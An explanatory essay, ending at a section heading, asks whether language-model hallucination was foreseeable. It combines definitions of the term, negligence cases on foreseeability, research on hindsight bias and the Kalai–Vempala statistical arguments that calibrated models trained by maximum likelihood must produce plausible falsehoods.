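# Was language-model hallucination a foreseeable product of next-token prediction?

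## What models fabricate and how they are trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. They may give a wrong date, a made-up quotation or a journal article that nobody wrote, all in the same confident prose as everything else. Researchers call such outputs hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong. The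 intended answer is apparently the Production Guild of Great Britain, a name that appears in a diagram in the paper.

Claude's answer does not fit the letters PGGB. Kalai and colleagues (most of them at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT) would expect a reliable human assistant to say "I don't know" or ask for more context, but none of the three answers did either. ChatGPT's answer did begin by saying that PGGB can stand for different things depending on context, but this means only that the abbreviation is ambiguous.

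Language models can fabricate an answer even when the prompt explicitly invites them to withhold one. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint that overlaps heavily with the *Nature* paper, describes a test in which the prompt asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, as day and month, only "if you know". In three attempts, one openly available model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's 2025 post of the same title adds that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

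### From text to chatbot

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which it represents as numbers. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word but sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. Kalai and colleagues say that models miscount the letters in a word partly because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability should fall on "Paris". After "PGGB stands for", it presumably spreads over many words that could begin the name of a company or a technical term. To write an answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the answer is complete. It sometimes picks a token other than the most likely one. Pantsar and Fabry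 (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that choosing randomly among the most probable tokens gives the text more of the variety of human writing. Because of this randomness, one question can yield three different birthdays. Each choice also constrains the next. Once an answer begins with "Polynomial", "Gaussian" is a good continuation, whatever PGGB means.

The probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers use maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on a very large body of text to make each token that actually came next more probable. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages; its successors are far larger. Nobody labels the statements in the text as true or false. According to OpenAI's post, the model receives only positive examples of fluent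 language and has to approximate the overall pattern.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. If the document so far is a question, the model may continue it with an answer or with a list of further questions. Developers therefore go on to post-training, which usually begins with fine-tuning. People write or select the replies a helpful assistant should give to sample requests, and developers train the model on those replies by the same next-token method used in pretraining.

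Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically follows. The model generates several answers to the same request, and people mark which they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the language model to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. The language model is now trained on scores for its own answers, whereas in fine-tuning on examples it learns to imitate someone else's. Many developers now add a further round on mathematics and programming tasks, where software can check the result.

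Judgements about truth therefore enter the process late, and only to the extent that the people who write the examples, compare the answers or set the tests can tell what is true and choose to reward it. Pantsar and Fabry list factual accuracy among the aims of fine-tuning, along with well-formed language and the avoidance of harmful content. They also argue that a false answer is not a bug in the ordinary sense, because the software is running as its programmers intended. Given the quantity of pretraining data and the limited resources for fine-tuning, they consider some factual mistakes inevitable. This is a reasonable reading of the design, but they published it in September 2024, when the failures were already well known, so it is not evidence that anyone expected them.

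### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers who study text generation long used a definition of hallucination suited to tasks like summarising, where the output should be faithful to a source. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) quotes it from a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, who called it the most inclusive and standard definition: content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The question about PGGB came with no source, and definitions for chatbots have shifted from faithfulness to truth. OpenAI's post describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and Kalai and colleagues write of "confident, plausible falsehoods".

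The shift is far from complete. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) examined text-based papers on hallucination from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident incorrect response. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a specific item, such as a date, a quotation or a reference. The three expansions of PGGB are fabrications.

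Hallucinations are hard to count even with a good definition. Kalai and colleagues cite Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) on the problem that one response may contain several claims, some of them vague. Claude's answer about PGGB contained at least two, the expansion and the stock-exchange listing, so an annotator could mark one hallucination or two. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by reasoning about an abstract set of errors without deciding edge cases. That is reasonable for a theorem, but anyone building a benchmark has to decide them. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to the yes-or-no label because hallucinations differ so much in severity. In a summary of a medical consultation, a false statement that the patient was vomiting could lead to inappropriate care, while the same false statement about the patient's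 wife probably would not.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes a fault in the output from a hallucination, where the output implies a false belief about the world. A misspelt greeting is only a fault, while mentioning an invented fund is a hallucination because it implies that the fund exists. The distinction is not always clear, since Kalai and colleagues also call a wrong letter count a hallucination.

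A hallucination is also not a lie in the usual sense. A liar believes one thing, asserts another and wants to mislead the hearer. Next-token prediction can generate "Perfect Guard Group Buy" without any of this, and the three answers give no sign that the models had the right expansion and withheld it.

The repetition of a common human error is harder to separate from fabrication. If a model states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the claim is plausible, false and confident, so it meets the definition. But the model didn't fabricate the claim; it reproduced what many people have written. The two kinds of error have different causes and so need different remedies. Cleaner training text would help with the Great Wall claim, but much less with PGGB if Kalai and colleagues are right that models would tend to hallucinate even with error-free training data.

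### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Pantsar and Fabry raise three objections to using it for language models. First, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what hallucinations are, so the comparison explains one unclear thing with another. Second, only a being with conscious perceptual experience can hallucinate, and there is no evidence that chatbots have such experience. Third, hallucination is a disorder of perception, whereas writing an answer is an action. They also cite critics who find the word stigmatising for people with mental illness.

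OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the term "hallucination" may invite people to think of the model as human, but used it anyway. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive for using the term, since it makes a product's weakness sound milder.

Some writers prefer "confabulation", including the technology journalist Benj Edwards, who argued for it in 2023. In human psychology, confabulation means filling a gap in memory convincingly, with no intention to deceive. Edwards admitted that the comparison was imperfect but thought it better than "hallucination", because a chatbot also fills gaps with plausible words. Pantsar and Fabry answer that this word, too, has several competing meanings in psychology. In the narrow sense that Edwards had in mind, it applies to people who seem to remember an event from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past.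 Gap-filling describes the PGGB answers fairly well, but it suggests a special process that starts when knowledge runs out. The model computes the next token in the same way for "Paris" as for "Polynomial".

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater built on this sameness when they proposed the term "bullshit" in 2024. They took the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for what people say without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, attends to the truth in order to hide it. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit "need not be false", in a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces.

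Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, from soft bullshit, which is not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its sentences look like claims to truth but are produced without concern for truth. They also make a case that it produces the hard kind, because its designers built it to seem to have beliefs and intentions.

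Pantsar and Fabry reject both versions. They say the argument for hard bullshit shifts from having intentions to having them ascribed by others, and then from the chatbot's intentions to those of its developers, for which there is no evidence. This seems right. They also object that soft bullshit still credits the chatbot with an agenda. This objection is less convincing, since soft bullshit is defined by the absence of an intention.

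The better reason to distinguish bullshit from hallucination is that "bullshit" describes how a sentence was produced, while "hallucination" describes whether it is false. Even a correct answer such as "Paris" would be bullshit on Frankfurt's account, so the term can't be used to count errors. It also fits a base model better than a finished chatbot, because post-training rewarded the chatbot for accuracy to some degree.

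Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three metaphors and write "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". Those words are safe but too broad, since they also cover misspellings and guesses that the reader knows are guesses. Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" covers either, but it is the field's usual word, and a writer can define it at the start and use it in a narrower sense. The word then does little harm as long as nobody draws conclusions about perception from it.

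### Four borderline cases

A model's guess can happen to be true. OpenAI's post gives the example of a model that has no information about a person's birthday and answers "September 10", which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, the model would be right about three times. Those three answers are not hallucinations, because they are true, but the model produced them in the same way as the other 997. A hallucination rate therefore understates how often a model answers without knowledge, and the gap is larger where a guess is more likely to be right, as in multiple-choice tests.

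Whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a user pastes in a company report with the wrong founding year and asks for a summary. By the older definition, a summary that repeats the wrong year is faithful, and one that silently corrects it is a hallucination. If the standard is truth about the world, these judgments are reversed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* proposes that anyone claiming a hallucination should first specify the reference world, the inputs visible to the model and a rule for cases where sources conflict. For a summary, the natural reference is the document, so repeating the wrong year is not a hallucination. If the user had asked when the company was founded, the natural reference would be the world, and the answer would be false but copied, like the sentence about the Great Wall.

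Fiction written on request is an easier case. A story about an invented professor contains false sentences, but no one offers them as fact. The reference world is the story, and a model can still contradict it, for instance by giving the professor a sister in chapter five after making her an only child in chapter one. The same professor would be a fabrication if the model named her when asked for real experts on a disease.

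The last case is a wrong answer marked as a guess. If ChatGPT had answered "I don't know this abbreviation, but it might be Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the expansion would still be wrong, but it would fall outside the definition because the model would not have stated it as known. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* likewise treats "I don't know" as expressed uncertainty. However, hedges vary in degree, and readers would learn nothing about any particular answer from a disclaimer attached to all of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own scoring, which sorts responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions, does not yet handle phrases such as "I would guess". Measurements in the field have failed to separate expressed uncertainty from confident error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two language models and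 found that they mostly measured expressed uncertainty, and gave it higher scores than confident errors.

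## What makes a failure foreseeable

A failure is foreseeable to a person at a given date if that person could have concluded, with reasonable thought and the evidence within reach, that it was likely enough to plan for. It is foreseen if someone did reach that conclusion, and expected if most competent people think it will probably happen. An inevitable failure will happen whether or not anyone could have known.

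A failure can be foreseeable without being inevitable. A driver who parks on a steep hill and leaves the handbrake off can foresee that the car may roll away, although it may stay where it is. A failure can also be inevitable but unforeseeable, as when a new medicine is certain to harm some patients through a mechanism that no biologist has discovered. And a failure can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it, because a whole profession can overlook something that any of its members could have worked out in an afternoon.

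Whether hallucination was foreseeable also depends on who was trying to foresee it and when. In 2021, an engineer at OpenAI could study unreleased models that a journalist had no access to. It is probably most useful to ask what a researcher who knew the published work on language models at a stated date could have foreseen, because anyone can still check what that researcher could have read.

### Kind, extent and manner

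In negligence law, a careless person is generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, so judges have had to be precise about foreseeability. Two cases set out how much of the harm the reasonable person must foresee.

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil spread to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and did serious damage. The trial judge found that the company responsible for the ship did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The wharf's owners had even argued that the spill must have been petrol because it burned. Under an older English rule, the company would still have had to pay because its carelessness directly caused the fire. In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council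 rejected that rule and asked whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". It held that the fire was not. The oil had also fouled the wharf owners' slipways, but the judges held that liability for one harm did not extend to a different, unforeseeable one.

A judge in the lower court had reasoned that an ordinary man, asked what caused the fire, would have named the spilled oil at once. The Privy Council answered that he might have, but that he would probably have added, "I never should have thought it possible." The same caution applies to hallucination. A convincing explanation today of why next-token prediction produces invented journal articles identifies a cause, but it doesn't show that a researcher in 2018 could have foreseen them unless that researcher already had the premises and could have drawn the inference.

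Findings about foreseeability also depend on the evidence the court hears. In a second case about the same fire, in 1966, other claimants presented different evidence, and the same court concluded that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords had to decide how exact the foresight must be. In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside. The younger boy knocked it into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded. He fell in and was badly burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion.

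The Lords allowed his appeal. A child who plays with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, and this child was burned. Lord Reid said that a defender is liable even if the damage is a good deal greater than anyone could have foreseen, and that it was no defence that a known source of danger had behaved unpredictably. The Post Office would have avoided liability only if the injury had differed in kind from what was foreseeable. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding was too fine to matter. He also quoted an earlier test by Lord Atkin, which requires injury to be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it, rather than a remote possibility. By that standard, saying that a language model might output anything does not count as foresight.

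Whether a failure was foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Hallucination was foreseeable before language models existed if the description is "computer programs make mistakes", but nobody could have foreseen that "a chatbot will say that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July". The definition of hallucination provides a sensible description between these two.

Foreseeing that kind of failure is different from foreseeing its scale, meaning how common and how harmful it would be. In *Hughes* the extent of the injury made no difference to liability, but scale matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release a product, since one false answer in ten thousand calls for different precautions from one in five. Persistence, or how long the failure lasts despite attempts to fix it, has no counterpart in either case, because the fire and the explosion were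 over within hours. Developers release new models every few months and try to fix the faults of the old ones, so one can ask whether they should have expected those fixes to fall short. The exact manner of the failure, such as which false birthday a model gives, can be left aside.

### What would count as evidence

A failure was foreseeable if a competent person could have derived it from what was known at the time, even if nobody did. A theorem published in 2025 may rest entirely on facts known in 2015 and still involve a step that nobody could fairly have been expected to take then.

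A dated statement is a different kind of evidence. If someone wrote in 2019 that language models would invent references, at least one person foresaw it, and others with the same information could probably have done so. But the statement might have been a lucky guess, so the reasons given for it matter as much as the statement itself. It is also weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

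Finding out what competent people expected requires surveys, forecasts or a record of what they did. A company that built a fact-checker into its first chatbot, for example, presumably expected false answers. If competent people generally expected a failure, that is good evidence that it was foreseeable. It is weaker evidence of the opposite if they were generally surprised, because they may all have neglected the same question.

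The three sorts of evidence can also give different results for a failure's kind, scale and persistence. A derivation might show that some false statements were inevitable, but not whether they would make up 1% or 30% of answers. A warning about the models of 2019 may not apply to those of 2026.

### Hindsight

Everyone who judges this evidence now knows how things turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgement. He gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how probable each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the description, while others also read a sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Fischhoff varied this outcome between groups, so most of these students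 were told something false.

For the war, the average answers of his English-speaking students were as follows.

| Outcome | Probability given by students told no outcome | Probability given by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

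Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. The reported outcome seemed more probable in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description of the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One set of students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale. They gave it 5.78 if they believed the British had won, 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 if they knew no outcome.

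In a second experiment he asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They had little success, and the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. In a third, he asked 94 students to guess other students' answers. Those who knew an outcome were guessing for people who did not, but they still gave that outcome a higher probability, by 8.7 points on average.

This last experiment is the closest to judging what AI researchers could have foreseen. The shift in relevance may be the greater danger. A sentence about made-up content in a 2017 paper looks like a clear warning to anyone who has used ChatGPT, while the surrounding complaints about dull or repetitive text look like background. A reader in 2017 might have given them equal weight, or worried more about the repetition.

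Later replications have had mixed results, with one success and two failures listed by FORRT in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12 in the expected direction. But the evidence for hindsight bias no longer depends on those short descriptions. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might.

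Hindsight bias is therefore a good reason to discount the claim that hallucination was obvious all along, but not to dismiss it. A shift of about ten points would not turn a remote possibility into a near certainty, and some things that look predictable afterwards really were. The bias is a stronger reason to distrust memory. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. A researcher who now recalls knowing in 2019 that chatbots would make things up may be sincere but wrong, so a document from 2019 is much better evidence.

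### Counting the warnings that came true

Even dated documents can mislead if people collect only the ones whose predictions came true. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff says that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the attack on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his work. Critics had blamed the American naval commander for missing signals of the attack, but those signals were buried in noise until the attack made them easy to pick out.

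Many predictions can come true by chance. Suppose that 100 commentators each make ten predictions about language models, and that each prediction has a 5% chance of coming true. About 50 will come true. Someone who later searches for correct warnings will find plenty, even if no commentator had any special insight. A fair assessment would also consider the other 950 predictions, or at least what else the successful commentators predicted. Specific predictions deserve more credit than vague ones, as do predictions that came with a reason, especially if the reason turned out to be the actual cause.

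Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries over the related question of whether a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it afterwards. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who held that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that the extra support comes from those grounds rather than from the timing.

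Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to show why predicting results counts for more than recording them afterward. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's forecast of heads far more. Maher argues that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, whereas copying down results requires no such method. By the same reasoning, a critic who correctly predicted several distinct failures of language models deserves more attention than one who got a single prediction right.

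Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that building a theory to fit known facts is a defective method only if nothing guards against overfitting. Data usually contain some random error, and a theory that someone adjusts until it matches every point will match the error too. Such an overfitted theory does badly on new data. Their suggestion seems right, because some theories built from the data are secure. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of computing a class's average test score from the list of scores. The result has to fit the list, and it is also true.

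An explanation of hallucination developed after ChatGPT appeared can still be good. It should have few adjustable parts, and it should imply something its authors did not use to build it, such as which kinds of facts models will get wrong most often. If they could have adjusted it just as easily to explain models that almost never invent references, its fit with the actual record would be weak evidence for it. An explanation that passes these tests is probably true, but whether anyone could have reached it in 2018 depends on what people knew then.

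### Foreseeability and blame

A developer may foresee that a chatbot will sometimes give false answers, judge that it will be useful anyway, warn its users and release it. Whether releasing it was wrong depends on the benefits, the harm and the quality of the warning, as well as on whether the false answers were foreseeable.

Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) discusses a harder case, that of a person who could have foreseen a harm but did not. In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He did not know of the danger, but would have if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith called the earlier neglect a "benighting act" because it left the doctor in the dark. He is to blame for that neglect. She found it much harder to justify also blaming him for the treatment, since he was trying to help and did not know he was doing harm.

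In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher rejected the assumption behind this doubt. He argued that people can be responsible for what they do unknowingly if they should have known better and their failure to notice comes from their own attitudes and habits. On his view, the doctor may be to blame for the injury too. The disagreement matters less for a company, because deciding what to test is part of releasing a product. A company that had reason to check whether its model invented references, but never did, could be criticized on either account.

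### A researcher in 2018

Suppose someone had asked a language-model researcher in 2018 what would happen if a much larger model, trained on large amounts of internet text, had to list articles on a medical topic. The researcher would have needed a few facts, all well known at the time, to predict that the model would invent references. Developers trained language models to assign high probability to the next word of existing text. References follow a rigid format, with names, a year, a title and a journal. Most articles are rarely cited, so each would appear in the training text only a few times, if at all. The model would also have no database to search.

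The researcher would then have had to infer that the format of a reference is much easier to learn than its contents, because the model sees the same format in thousands of different references but sees the title of a particular article in only a handful of passages. The model also would not learn from the training text to stop when it did not know a reference, because people hardly ever write under the heading "References" that they cannot think of any.

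A model can predict each word of a title well and still produce a title that nobody wrote. The probability of a whole title is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8 at each of ten steps, which would be very good for ordinary prose, sampling from its probabilities will reproduce the title with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Most of the remaining 89% would be fluent titles on the right subject that belong to no real article. Always choosing the most probable word would reproduce this title, but not one for which the model had learned the wrong word as most probable.

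This reasoning required no mathematics beyond what the researcher used every day, and text-generation researchers had already published examples of invented content in other tasks. But someone could reasonably have objected that a large enough network might memorise most of the references it saw, in which case the probabilities would be close to 1 and the problem would shrink. To predict hallucination, the researcher would have had to judge that there would be more rare references than the model could memorise.

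To predict the scale of the problem, a researcher in 2018 would have had to guess how people would use language models as well as how the models would behave. Language models then mostly worked inside other software, such as speech recognition and translation, and ChatGPT was four years away. The researcher would have had to expect that millions of people would ask a text predictor factual questions and that many would not check the answers. To predict whether the problem would persist, the researcher would also have had to predict how well later remedies would work, including training on human preferences and connecting models to search engines. Developers had not yet tried most of these remedies on large models.

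Anyone who writes out this derivation now already knows the outcome, as Fischhoff's students did. Choosing to ask about medical references also depends on hindsight, since a researcher in 2018 had little reason to pick that question over many others. Researchers could have taken these steps at the time, but a fair test of foreseeability would also require evidence that someone had a reason to take them.

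## Why maximum-likelihood training yields plausible falsehoods

A researcher in 2018 could also have started from the cross-entropy loss. For a piece of text x, the loss is −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gives to x. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over the training text.

With natural logarithms, text that the model gave a probability of one in ten adds 2.3 to the loss, text at one in a thousand adds 6.9, and text at one in a million adds 13.8. Text given zero probability adds an infinite amount, so a model that rules out anything in the data gets the worst possible score, however well it predicts the rest.

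Giving probability to text that never occurs raises the loss little by comparison. Suppose that the training text contains only true statements, and that a perfect model shifts a tenth of its probability to false ones. Each true statement then has 0.9 times its former probability, and the loss rises by −log 0.9, or about 0.1. The false statements raise the loss only by taking probability away from the true ones.

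This asymmetry alone does not predict much hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that any model that gives every string some probability will sometimes produce falsehoods, but that these could be very rare. The rate depends on what the best-fitting model does when its training data do not determine the answer.

### A birthday the model has never seen

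Suppose the training text contains many exchanges in which someone asks for a person's birthday. Writers give the correct date 90% of the time and otherwise write "I don't know". The model then gets the same question about a person who never appeared in the data.

The model has no information about the date, so it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 days. It still needs a probability, a, of stating any date at all. If writers treat this person like the others, the expected loss is

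−0.9 log(a/365) − 0.1 log(1 − a)

The loss is lowest at a = 0.9, where it is about 5.63. A more cautious model that stated a date only 10% of the time would have a loss of 7.39. A model that always abstained would have an infinite loss, because real writers usually give a date. The best-fitting model therefore names a day 90% of the time, and 364 of every 365 such answers are wrong. This makes nearly 90% of its replies about strangers false, even though its training text was free of errors and included plenty of abstentions.

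The model learns when to say "I don't know" from writers, whose abstentions reflect gaps in their own knowledge. Those gaps have little to do with the gaps in the model's training data, so adding more abstentions to the text would help only crudely. If writers abstained half the time, the model would invent birthdays for half of the people whose birthdays it had not learned and withhold half of the birthdays it had learned. It might do somewhat better by learning that writers abstain more often about obscure people, who are also least likely to appear in its training data.

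### The premises

The birthday example depends on four premises:

1. Some facts follow no pattern, so nobody can work them out from other facts.
2. Many of these facts occur only once in the training data, or never.
3. Maximum-likelihood training produces a calibrated model.
4. The model answers by sampling from the probabilities it has learned.

Kalai and Vempala illustrate facts without a pattern with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that wrote such sentences by itself would nearly always describe lunches that never happened. By contrast, a model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about such facts. They add that lunches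 would also be learnable if enough people ate the same thing every day.

The premise about rare facts can be made precise with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 belong to species that appear only once in the catch. The estimated chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

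This works because a butterfly picked at random from the 1,000 has exactly a 5% chance of belonging to a species absent from the other 999, and the next butterfly caught is in almost the same position. In general, a species with probability p adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass after n catches and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of singletons, so the two sums are nearly equal when n is large. The estimate works for any distribution of species, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

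For language models, the observations are statements of fact in the training text. If a fifth of them appear only once, about a fifth of further statements from the same source would be new. A larger corpus need not reduce this share. Kalai and Vempala note that in power-law distributions, where a few items are very common and many are rare, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once even as the data grow. Obituaries and the minutes of public meetings are likely sources of facts that appear only once.

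The standard illustration of calibration is the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 example of a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other forecasts. She may still be a poor forecaster, since she could be calibrated by forecasting the year's average chance of rain every day.

Training pushes a model towards calibration because miscalibration leaves an easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose a class of statements makes up 80% of real text but gets 70% of the model's probability. Scaling that class up to 80%, and everything else down to 20%, reduces the loss by about 0.026. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of such a gap equals the rate at which the loss changes as rescaling begins, so if the gap is not zero, the loss is not at a minimum. A network flexible enough to make the correction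 should therefore end up with a small gap, though the argument does not guarantee this for every network or every stage of training.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala combined these premises in a theorem about a deliberately simple world. Each document states at most one arbitrary fact. All the training documents are true, and they are independent draws from one unchanging source. There are far more possible falsehoods than facts, as there are far more possible lunches than actual ones. After training, every statement that the model has not seen is equally likely to be true. The model writes without a prompt. In this world, with a probability of at least 99%,

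hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. For large n and a large surplus of falsehoods, the last two terms almost vanish.

In the proof, a calibrated model must give the statements absent from its training data, as a group, about as much probability as they have in real text, an amount called the missing mass. Because the model cannot distinguish the true statements in this group from the far more numerous false ones, almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all lunch reports in the training data occur only once, about half of the lunch reports a calibrated model generates will be false.

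This bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude program that usually repeats a random training fact. The rest of the time, at a rate equal to the share of facts seen once, it picks an unseen statement at random. With high probability, the program is nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than that share.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" defines calibration over pieces of information rather than words, because trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated for the next word but mostly write gibberish. A model must be fluent before its errors become plausible falsehoods, which would explain why older models trained on similar text with a similar objective had this problem less.

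Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework defines truth narrowly, since a fact is any statement that the source could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia is a fact and everything absent from it is a hallucination. They also prove that a model cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability.

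This result helps explain why a model produces falsehoods. Calibration leads it to make statements that are not in its data, and those statements are usually wrong because there is no pattern to learn from. Without an extra assumption about probabilities, one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds no longer rules anything out once the corpus is large enough, which might suggest that more data could eliminate the problem. Das and Srivastava's version of the bound does not weaken as the corpus grows, so more data cannot help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

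### From writing to classifying

Kalai and Vempala left out prompts and abstentions, which both matter for chatbots. OpenAI's 2025 preprint and the later *Nature* article added them by comparing text generation with the yes-or-no task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a quiz. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this quiz. It answers "valid" if it gives the statement a probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "invalid" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

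err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of quiz items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements. For a birthday there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the model and real text in the total probability of statements above the 1/|E| threshold.

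The proof has two cases. If the model accepts a false statement in the quiz, it gives that statement a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, while the quiz draws it with half that probability. Accepted falsehoods therefore appear in the model's output at least twice as often as in the quiz. If the model rejects true statements, some real text falls below the threshold. In a calibrated model, the total probability of everything below the threshold must be about the same as in real text. Valid statements there can account for a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so errors make up the rest.

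If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the model can do little better than chance on the quiz, so err_iiv is close to one half and the bound on err is close to one. If the pattern is easy to learn, as with spelling, err_iiv and the bound are both close to zero.

The same inequality covers mistakes unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The model's prediction depends only on the last two words, "out of", which are the same in both sentences. It therefore cannot match "her mind" to one and "his mind" to the other, and must get at least half of the completions wrong. More training text would not fix this. Kalai and colleagues also mention questions that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.

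### What the bound gives for birthdays

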